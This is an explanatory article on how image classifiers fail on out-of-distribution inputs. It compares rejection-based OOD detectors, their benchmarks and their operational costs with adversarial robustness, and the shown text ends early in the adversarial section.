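# Out-of-Distribution Rejection and Adversarial Robustness as Responses to Neural Network Failure in New Domains

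## How neural networks fail on inputs unlike their training data

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The trained network usually does well on new inputs from the same source as the examples, but it can fail badly on inputs from elsewhere, often with no outward sign. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) still count this brittleness as a significant barrier to real-world use.

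Researchers respond to this problem with different aims. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and rejection, they want the system to recognize an unfamiliar input and decline to answer. In adversarial robustness, they try to keep the network correct when an opponent slightly alters the input to fool it. In domain generalization and domain adaptation, they want correct answers in the new setting, but only in domain adaptation do developers see data from that setting beforehand. These aims overlap less than one might expect, and on some inputs they require opposite behaviour.

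### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Take a classifier for cats and dogs. Its training set consists of photographs $x$ with labels $y$, which statisticians treat as draws from a probability distribution $P$, the training distribution. Training searches for a function $f$ with a small average loss,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers. Developers then check $f$ on held-out photographs, which come from the same $P$ but played no part in training. An input from $P$ is in-distribution (ID), and an input from any other distribution is OOD.

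Both steps depend only on $P$. A drawing of a cat contributes nothing to the average, so two functions that agree on photographs get the same score even if they disagree widely on drawings. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's random starting point, and tested them on deliberately shifted or modified data. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, networks that performed equally well on held-out data performed differently on these stress tests.

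That divergence matters because a more familiar explanation of failure, a misleading pattern in the training data, does not predict it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The ink was a good clue in the training images but would be missing where the tool was supposed to work. Every copy trained on those images should share that defect. When copies fail in different ways, the training data allowed more than one solution, and the seed determined which one each copy learned.

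In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study an idealised case, infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent with a squared-error loss. They prove that for a broad class of these networks, there is a training set for which the expected output grows without bound as the input moves away from the data. Adding a single layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, keeps the expected output bounded everywhere, whatever the training set, although a bounded output can still be wrong. This guarantee depends on how the network is trained as well as on its architecture, because they also show that some weight settings with layer normalisation reach the lowest possible training loss and still produce unbounded outputs.

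### Features, logits and softmax

It helps to open the network up a little. Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations*, split it into a feature extractor and a predictor. The extractor turns pixels into a list of intermediate numbers, the features. The predictor turns the features into one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

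$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax converts logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog into probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The largest probability is the network's confidence. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so doubling the logits to 8 and 2 widens the gap and raises the confidence to about 0.998. The probabilities of the listed classes always sum to 1, so a two-class network cannot express "neither" and must divide all the probability for an aeroplane between cat and dog.

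A good modern network's confidence on familiar inputs is close to the maximum of 1. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on stopping outsiders from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Although this figure covers only familiar images, it shows why a confidence of 0.99, for example, is weaker evidence of familiarity than it sounds.

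### Semantic and covariate shift

A semantic shift brings in classes that the network never saw in training, so none of its labels is correct. This happens when a network with no aeroplane label is given a picture of an aeroplane. A covariate shift changes the inputs but not their correct labels, so a drawing of a cat should still be labelled as a cat. Ghassemi and Fazl-Ersi (2022), in *A Comprehensive Review of Trends, Applications and Challenges In Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mention another example of covariate shift, in which images come from different hospitals' scanners.

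Khaitan and Banerjee measured how much a network's patterns of strong connections differ between classes. Under a covariate shift from ordinary photographs to stylised renditions of the same kinds of object, the average separation in InceptionV3, an image classifier, fell from 0.3650 to 0.0635. The measure is their own proxy for robustness, and the stylised set covers fewer classes, so the size of the drop deserves less weight than its direction.

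Papers differ on whether adversarial perturbations count as covariate shift. In statistics, covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. This formula alone does not exclude the aeroplane, since a new class also changes $p(x)$, so one must also check whether any label on the network's list is still right. Sayyed and colleagues use the formula and allow that a deliberate perturbation can cause such a shift, just as fog or a new camera can. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, classify adversarial perturbations as covariate shift. This fits the definition, because a photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat. Ghassemi and Fazl-Ersi nevertheless put adversarial perturbations in a separate category, because noise comes from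 a random process while an attacker designs the change to mislead the model. Their division is better for comparing remedies. Fog does not single out the pixels to which a particular network is most sensitive, so a network that copes with fog on average may have no defence against an attacker who does.

Classes can also become more or less frequent while looking the same, as when a detector trained in a city is used in the countryside, where animals are far more common. Sayyed and colleagues call this a prior shift, and it raises different problems from those discussed here.

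### Confident errors

Two findings from the 2010s suggested that a neural network's confidence does not reliably fall on inputs unlike its training data. If it did, rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold would catch most of the failures on such inputs.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by mutating them at random, running each one through a trained network, and keeping the image that the network classified with the highest confidence for each class. On a network for handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to find images that looked like static to humans but that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. Mutating individual pixels gave a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000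 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. Evolving regular patterns instead gave a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a class given the input, which amounts to drawing borders between classes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the region on the cat side of a border is vastly larger than the region that actual cat images occupy, so an image deep inside the cat side can score high without resembling a cat. A model of $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself, might in principle identify such images as improbable.

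One fix is to retrain the network with the fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet, this cut the network's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. On the digits, it did not help, even after 15 rounds. All of these images came from a deliberate search for inputs that fool the network, so they show that many confident errors exist, but not how often an ordinary unfamiliar photograph produces one.

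Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for one common type of network the problem is built in. A ReLU unit passes on its input when it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of such units cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. There are only finitely many regions and each is convex, so the path must eventually enter one region and stay there. From then on each logit changes in proportion to $\alpha$ at its own rate, the gap between the top logit and the others widens without limit, and softmax does the rest:

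$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \, p(k \mid \alpha x) = 1 \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical linear parts within a region. No confidence threshold catches these inputs, and dividing all the logits by a constant does not help. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training points, avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues show that these networks assign almost equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from the data.

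The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues concede, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot be scaled indefinitely. They still tested the construction on random noise images. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling factor of 8.1. After they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them.

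Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as test data moved further from the training data, predictions often drifted towards the best answer a network could give if it ignored the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in training, such as an even split for a balanced cat-dog set. They saw the drift on eight datasets, with images and with text. The drift seems to happen because unfamiliar inputs yield features that shrink on their way through the layers, until constants stored in the network dominate the output. There were exceptions. Digits altered by a simple attack produced larger features and moved predictions away from that answer. A network that estimates age from faces gave higher ages as speckled noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and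 colleagues do not claim to know in general when the drift will occur.

These results are compatible. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Confidence fell, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but it stayed far above the 0.1 that an even spread of probability over ten classes would give.

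### How researchers measure success

The usual measures of a detector compare its scores on ID and OOD inputs. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With confidence as the score, the CIFAR-10 network above had a fairly high AUROC of 0.850 against house numbers, but its FPR95 was 0.783, meaning that at that threshold it accepted nearly four in five house numbers as familiar.

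Robustness to attack has to be defined with a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, because an unlimited attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. An adversarial example is an altered input $x' = x + \delta$ that makes the network err, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed in a stated norm, $\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$. Under the maximum norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range. With that budget, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on altered images was 1.000. Its AUROC for distinguishing them from unaltered images was 0.034, far worse than guessing, because the altered images scored higher than the unaltered ones.

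Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly at every point within the budget. An attack cannot try every point, so it gives only an upper bound. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%, and a better attack may lower this bound.

### Five inputs, four aims

Suppose the cat-dog classifier, trained only on photographs, receives five inputs. In the table, "Not addressed" means that the standard form of the aim sets no requirement for that input.

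| Input | Kind of shift | Reject | Withstand | Generalize | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed cat | None (ID) | Answer "cat" | Answer "cat" | Answer "cat" | Answer "cat" |
| Drawn cat | Covariate | Answer "cat" if the detector is for new classes; reject if it is for any shift | Not addressed | Answer "cat" without having trained on drawings | Answer "cat" after adjusting to drawings |
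| Photographed cat that an attacker altered | Adversarial | Not addressed | Answer "cat" | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Aeroplane | Semantic | Reject | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Aeroplane that an attacker altered to look familiar to the network | Semantic and adversarial | Reject, though only robust OOD detection covers the alteration | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

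Adversarial robustness does not ensure that a network handles unfamiliar inputs correctly. Karunanayake and colleagues define a robust model as one whose output stays the same for every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, $f(x+\delta) = f(x)$. A network with no aeroplane class could meet this condition on an image of an aeroplane by answering "dog" every time.

The altered cat is less clear-cut. A detector may happen to flag it, and Sayyed and colleagues treat rejecting inputs that a perturbation has probably corrupted as a legitimate defence. But an attacker can also target the detector. Karunanayake and colleagues describe attacks that make it accept an OOD input as in-distribution and attacks that make it reject an in-distribution image, such as an ordinary photo of a cat.

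The aims of rejection and generalization conflict on the drawn cat. Rejecting the drawing discards an answer that might have been correct, which counts as a failure in domain generalization. Karunanayake and colleagues note that most work on OOD detection looks for new classes, and by that standard a detector that rejects the drawing is also wrong, because cat is not a new class. Someone who has no evidence that the classifier can handle drawings may still prefer rejection. Sayyed and colleagues lean toward detection in extreme cases, where the shifted inputs bear no resemblance to the training distribution. They say that adapting the network to such inputs without further knowledge or labels is extremely hard, while detection remains workable.

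## The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will mislabel a picture of an aeroplane however many cats and dogs it trains on, because neither label is correct. Researchers who favour rejection conclude that the only correct output in such cases is a refusal. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe the ideal classifier as one that can tell whether an input's true label is on its list and, if it is, picks that label.

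Rejecting an unfamiliar input is useful because someone or something else can then take over. Karunanayake and colleagues want a driving system to alert the driver and hand over control when it meets an unfamiliar scene. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, mention a food-sorting line where a foreign material that could trigger allergies turns up. A sorter that must assign every item to one of its food classes will send the material on with the food.

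Rejection is also practical because many detectors are post hoc, meaning engineers add them to a network after training. Adding one does not change the network's accuracy on familiar inputs or require engineers to collect examples of unfamiliar ones beforehand.

### Ambiguous inputs and new inputs

The idea of letting a classifier abstain is older than deep learning. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, analysed it in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a rejection costs $c$, the price of having a person look. Answering with label $k$ has an expected cost of $1 - p(k \mid x)$, so rejection is cheaper than the best available answer exactly when

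$$\max_k \, p(k \mid x) < 1 - c.$$

With a rejection penalty of $c = 0.1$, the system should answer only if its best label has at least a 90% chance of being right. With $K$ labels, the most likely label has a probability of at least $1/K$, so the system should always answer if the penalty is greater than $1 - 1/K$.

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct and the list of labels is complete. For the aeroplane the list is incomplete, and the rule needs another term. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that no label on the list is right, and let $p(k \mid x)$ now mean the probability of label $k$ given that some label is. The system should then reject when

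$$(1 - q(x)) \, \max_k \, p(k \mid x) < 1 - c.$$

Either factor can make the product small. Take $c = 0.1$ again, and a blurred photograph that certainly shows a cat or a dog, with a probability of 0.55 for cat. The product is 0.55, and the system should reject the photograph because the two known labels are close in probability. For a photograph of an aeroplane, $p(\text{dog} \mid x)$ might be 0.98 and $q(x)$ 0.99. The product is then about 0.01, and the system should reject the photograph because the input is new.

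The two cases also call for different responses after the rejection. A person can label the blurred photograph by choosing between the existing labels, and more training photographs would make such cases rarer. Labelling the aeroplane correctly requires adding a new label.

Training on cats and dogs gives an estimate of $p(k \mid x)$ but not of $q(x)$. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish label uncertainty, which is about which known label is right, from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input is new. They doubt that a classifier trained only on known classes can supply OOD uncertainty at all. Designers of detectors hope that some quantity inside the network will at least rise and fall with OOD uncertainty, and they have tried quantities taken from the logits or the features.

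### Scores from the logits

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed what became the standard baseline, the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x).$$

The detector flags an input as OOD when this confidence falls below a threshold. Chow compared the same quantity with $1 - c$, so the detector flags ambiguous inputs by design, but it flags novel ones only if their logits happen to be close together.

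Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tried in 2017 to widen the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their method, ODIN, starts by dividing every logit by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At a high temperature, such as 1,000, all the probabilities lie near $1/K$. Confidence then no longer bunches up just below 1, and the small differences that remain depend on how far the top logit stands above the average logit. Next, ODIN changes each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

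$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k \, p_T(k \mid x)\right).$$

The score is the highest probability the network assigns to any class for $\tilde{x}$. Liang and colleagues found that this nudge usually raises the score of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones. The method requires an extra backward and forward pass through the network for every input. An attacker can also use the same gradient to make an unfamiliar image score as familiar.

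Softmax throws away the overall level of the logits. Suppose that a three-class network produces logits of (4, 1, 0) for one image and (10, 7, 6) for another. The gaps are identical, so the top softmax probability is 0.936 both times, and dividing by a temperature cannot tell the two apart. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the level:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}.$$

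(The energy proper is the negative of this.) For the first image the sum is $e^4 + e^1 + e^0 \approx 58.3$, and its logarithm is 4.07. For the second the score is 10.07. A threshold of 7, for instance, would reject the first image and accept the second. An exact identity connects the scores:

$$\log S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k z_k - S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

Softmax confidence therefore measures the top logit against the energy score, and the level common to all the logits cancels out.

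Kang and colleagues found that features tend to shrink on unfamiliar inputs. Smaller features usually mean smaller logits, which is one reason the overall level of the logits might be related to familiarity. But ordinary training does not enforce this connection, because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which do not change with the level. The case for energy therefore rests on how trained networks happen to behave.

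Several later detectors alter the features before computing the energy. ReAct clips unusually large activations, while ASH prunes many activations and rescales the rest.

### Scores from the features

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. One runs the training images through the network, records the feature vector $\phi(x)$ of each, and computes a mean $\mu_c$ for every class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features spread around their class means. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input from class $c$ is

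$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c),$$

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest class, $\min_c d_c(x)$. A large value means an unfamiliar input.

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the cat mean along the first feature has a squared distance of $2^2/2^2 = 1$, which is unremarkable for a cat image. An image 2 units away along the second feature has a squared distance of $2^2/0.5^2 = 16$, because cat images vary much less in that direction.

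Mahalanobis distance has two common refinements. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to each class, so features that are unusual for every class count for less. Mahalanobis++, which Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein introduced in 2025, first scales each feature vector to unit length, which makes the method more reliable across network architectures.

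The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its mean. If cat images form two clusters, at $-5$ and $+5$ along some feature, their mean is 0, and an input at 0 gets a perfect score although no cat image lies anywhere near it. Yiyou Sun and colleagues avoided the assumption in 2022 by using the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image in feature space:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\left\lVert \hat{\phi}(x) - \hat{\phi}_{(k)} \right\rVert_2,$$

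where the hats indicate vectors of unit length. In the example with two clusters, an input midway between them would be far from every neighbour. The price is that the system must store the training features and search them for every input.

Logit scores and feature scores tend to reject different inputs, as Krumpl and colleagues showed with 56 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, each trained by a different recipe. Softmax confidence distinguished familiar images that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong with an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.632 for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours did better at distinguishing OOD images from misclassified familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.840 compared with 0.677 for softmax. When the familiar images were correctly classified, the two scores were closer, at 0.891 for nearest neighbours and 0.907 for softmax. So softmax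 confidence is a fair implementation of Chow's original rule, but it does poorly at distinguishing hard familiar images from new ones. It may be enough for a developer who wants to intercept likely errors of any kind, but one who wants to detect new classes specifically has reason to prefer distances.

### Training on outliers

All of these scores leave the network's training alone. Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed in 2018 to change it. In outlier exposure, the developer collects auxiliary images that belong to none of the classes and adds a second term to the loss:

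$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P_{\text{aux}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x')\right].$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all the classes for an outlier $x'$. If the cat-dog classifier gives a lorry probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the second penalty is 1.52. At 0.5 and 0.5 it reaches its minimum of 0.69. This is meant to teach the network to spread its probability on other unfamiliar images too, including kinds absent from the training data, so that softmax confidence becomes a better detector.

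An alternative is to add a "none of these" class and train the network to assign the outliers to it. Suppose an image produces logits of 2 for cat and 4 for dog. A two-class network gives "dog" a probability of 0.88. If the "none of these" class is added and has a logit of 7, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.05 and "none of these" gets 0.95.

The extra class distinguishes inputs that are ambiguous between known classes from inputs that belong to none of them. After outlier exposure, a cat-dog classifier should assign probabilities near 0.5 and 0.5 to both an ambiguous cat-dog photograph and an aeroplane, whereas with an extra class only the aeroplane should move to "none of these". Both methods depend on the outliers used in training, though, and Nguyen and colleagues had mixed results when they added a class of fooling images. Training on outliers may also change how the network handles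 familiar classes in unfamiliar styles.

### How benchmarks test detectors

Researchers usually test a detector by training a classifier on one dataset, which they treat as in-distribution, then mixing that dataset's test images with images from other datasets whose classes do not overlap with it. OpenOOD standardises this procedure for about 40 methods. It splits the OOD datasets into near-OOD, which are hard to distinguish from the training classes, and far-OOD, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain small photographs of other objects, and the far sets show digits, textures and scenery.

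Zhang and colleagues found similarity of meaning too ambiguous for sorting datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD groups for ImageNet, with its 1,000 diverse classes. They sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them instead, so near-OOD detection on ImageNet is harder than far-OOD detection partly because of how the groups were defined.

Much of the work in building such a benchmark is cleaning the data. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also corrected an error in the first version of OpenOOD, in which the training outliers shared classes with the test sets, so detection became ordinary classification.

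Papers also disagree about what a detector should reject. *MM++* (2026) counts ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, as near-OOD, so a detector scores well by rejecting those images. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, which includes covariate shift, counts the same images as in-distribution and rewards a detector for accepting them. Zhang and colleagues report that this test was a significant challenge for every approach they tried.

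In the standard test, which targets only semantic shift, they obtained the following AUROCs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
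| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

No score is best in every test. The nearest-neighbour score ranks first in both CIFAR-10 columns but second to last on near-OOD images for ImageNet. With ImageNet, the energy score improves on softmax for far-OOD images but not for near-OOD ones. The original Mahalanobis score does little better than guessing on those near-OOD images, and most of the improvement over it comes from subtracting the background distance.

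The training recipe matters as well. Krumpl and colleagues found that the kind of test set explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the interaction between recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than the recipe or the detector alone. Average detection improved as the networks' accuracy rose to that of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly for networks with more elaborate training. A detector that ranks first on a leaderboard with a standard network may therefore be mediocre with the network a developer uses.

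### The best current results

Recent methods have improved on softmax confidence, most clearly for far-OOD images. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much an image's features would add to the diversity of each class's training features. They compute a simplified form of this measure, based on how closely the image's feature vector aligns with the main direction of the class's features. They weight the result by the network's class probabilities, so the score uses both features and logits.

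Across three architectures on ImageNet, their detector had an average AUROC of 0.885, against 0.817 for softmax confidence. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 39% of the OOD images, while softmax accepted 60%. Results varied widely between OOD sets. The detector accepted 13% of the images in iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of plant and animal photographs, but 76% of those in SSB-hard, a near-OOD set drawn from 980 other ImageNet categories. Softmax did hardly worse on SSB-hard, accepting 81%. On CIFAR-100 the detector's average AUROC was 0.823 against 0.786 for softmax, a modest gain after ten years of work. The developers ran these tests themselves, although they tuned the detector on random noise and not on the OOD sets.

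Models trained on captioned images, of which CLIP is the best known, can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. They can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with "negative" texts that describe other things. A CLIP-based detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.967 on Textures, a far-OOD set, and 0.842 on NINCO, a hand-picked near-OOD set, where it accepted 61% of the new images as familiar. It did better than the Vendi score on Textures and worse on NINCO. Because CLIP was trained on a huge range of captioned pictures, "new" in this test means only that an image's class is absent from the list of known classes. The image may still resemble some of CLIP's training data.

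Some of the highest published scores depend on access to OOD data. Zhang and colleagues obtained a near-OOD AUROC of 0.883 with outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.803 for softmax confidence without it. In the results by test set in *AOE* (2026), the lead comes from Tiny ImageNet, where outlier exposure scored 0.999. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.767, no better than the 0.785 of Pasarkar and Dieng's plain softmax baseline. OpenOOD's training outliers and Tiny ImageNet's pictures both come from ImageNet. Their classes differ, but the network could apparently learn what ImageNet pictures look like and apply that to the test.

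Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the same effect for post-hoc detectors. They first ran the usual check, fitting each detector on one half of an OOD dataset and testing it on the other half. Then they fitted it only on other OOD datasets and tested it on the one left out. A linear detector that used all the features scored 0.989 on ImageNet in the first test and 0.917 in the second. On CIFAR-100 it dropped from 0.945 to 0.747. A score with no fitted constants, which they built from the Mahalanobis distances to all the classes, reached 0.808 on CIFAR-100, so fitting on OOD data was worse than fitting nothing for recognising novelty from a new source.

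They trace the gap to geometry. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement of an OOD dataset's average features from those of the familiar data, and $\theta_t$ the angle between this displacement and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. For a linear detector, the separation that it loses on the unseen dataset is

$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert \, (1 - \cos \theta_t).$$

If every kind of novelty moved the features in the same direction, the angle would be zero (a cosine of 1) and a detector fitted on one kind would work on the rest. The average cosine was only 0.418 for detectors given information about which known class an image was near, but 0.910 for those given the distances without the class names. The common practice of choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set did not inflate the results.

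### From a score to a decision

AUROC does not account for the threshold a system uses or how rare new inputs are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are new. Its detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 60% of new ones, which is roughly how softmax confidence performed on ImageNet in Pasarkar and Dieng's tests. The detector rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. It also rejects 40 of the 100 new inputs and accepts the other 60. About 93% of its 535 rejections are therefore false alarms.

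A better detector would lower the share of false alarms only modestly. If it accepted only 39% of new inputs, the rate for the Vendi score, it would reject 61 of them, and 89% of its rejections would still be false alarms. Even a detector that caught every new input would have a false-alarm share of 83%, because under the convention of accepting 95% of familiar inputs, it would still reject 495 of them. The share depends mostly on how common new inputs are. If they made up 10% of the stream, the first detector would reject 450 familiar and 400 new inputs, and 53% of its rejections would be false alarms.

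A developer can cut the false alarms to about 50 by moving the threshold to accept, say, 99.5% of familiar inputs. More new inputs then get through, and the developer can't tell how many more from the 95% figures in papers. Some of the false alarms are also useful. If softmax confidence is the score, the 495 familiar inputs rejected at the 95% threshold will include a disproportionate number that the network would have misclassified, and a person who checks them will correct those errors.

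### When the fallback is overloaded

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty $c$ to the work each rejection creates, which is reasonable as long as rejections arrive at a steady rate. Suppose the 10,000 inputs above arrive every hour and the staff can handle 600 rejections an hour. They can keep up with 535 rejections, but if some event raises the number to 1,200, the queue grows by 600 an hour, and after one hour a newly rejected input has to wait another hour for an answer. Rejections are likely to cluster like this because a change in the surroundings affects every input at once.

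On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and put out traffic lights over a wide area. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo does not attribute the requests to an OOD detector, so the case is not evidence of how well such detectors work. It does show that a fallback of requesting confirmation can become backlogged in a large outage even if it was adequate in smaller ones.

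An event that creates unfamiliar inputs can also disable the fallback for handling them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and pointed to the danger when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Unlike a photo classifier's refusal, which takes a minute of someone's time, a robotaxi's stop at a junction affects the surrounding traffic before help arrives.

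In Chow's terms, a growing queue raises $c$ and so lowers the confidence the system should require before it answers. The system should therefore answer more often during the same event that made its inputs less familiar. Waymo is moving in this direction by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It describes the old confirmation rules as a precaution from its early deployment that it is now adapting to its present scale.

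## The case for staying correct under the worst small change

Rejecting an input is a poor defence against deliberate attacks because it passes the work to someone else, and an attacker who can make ordinary photographs look unfamiliar can create as much of that work as they like. And if a photograph shows a cat and "cat" is one of the network's labels, a correct answer exists. Researchers in adversarial robustness want the network to give that answer despite any small change the attacker has made.

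The objection to ordinary training is that it optimises an average. A test accuracy of 95% means that the network errs on one in twenty inputs drawn at random from $P$. Suppose that every correctly classified photograph has a misclassified one very close to it. Random draws almost never land on the misclassified ones, so they barely affect the average, but an attacker searches for them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, name face recognition, malware detection and vision for autonomous cars as systems where this matters. They also argue that, even without an attacker, a network that changes its answer when a person would see no difference has not learned the underlying concept robustly.

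Both concerns rest on the principle that a network's answer should stay the same under any change to its input that preserves the correct label. To train for this, developers must specify which changes count. Mądry and colleagues define a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations, usually all those of size at most $\varepsilon$ in the maximum norm. On CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ is customarily 8/255, so the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) by up to about 3% of its range.

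### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why 3% can be enough. Let the score be $w \cdot x + b$, with a positive score meaning "cat" and a negative one "dog". To lower the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker moves each input by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, $\delta = -\varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(w)$, and the score falls by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i} |w_i|.$$

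With 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72, so changing every input by 8/255 can lower the score by about 0.96. That is enough for a photograph with a seemingly safe score of 0.9 to be classified as a "dog", though each input contributes only about 0.0003 to the drop.

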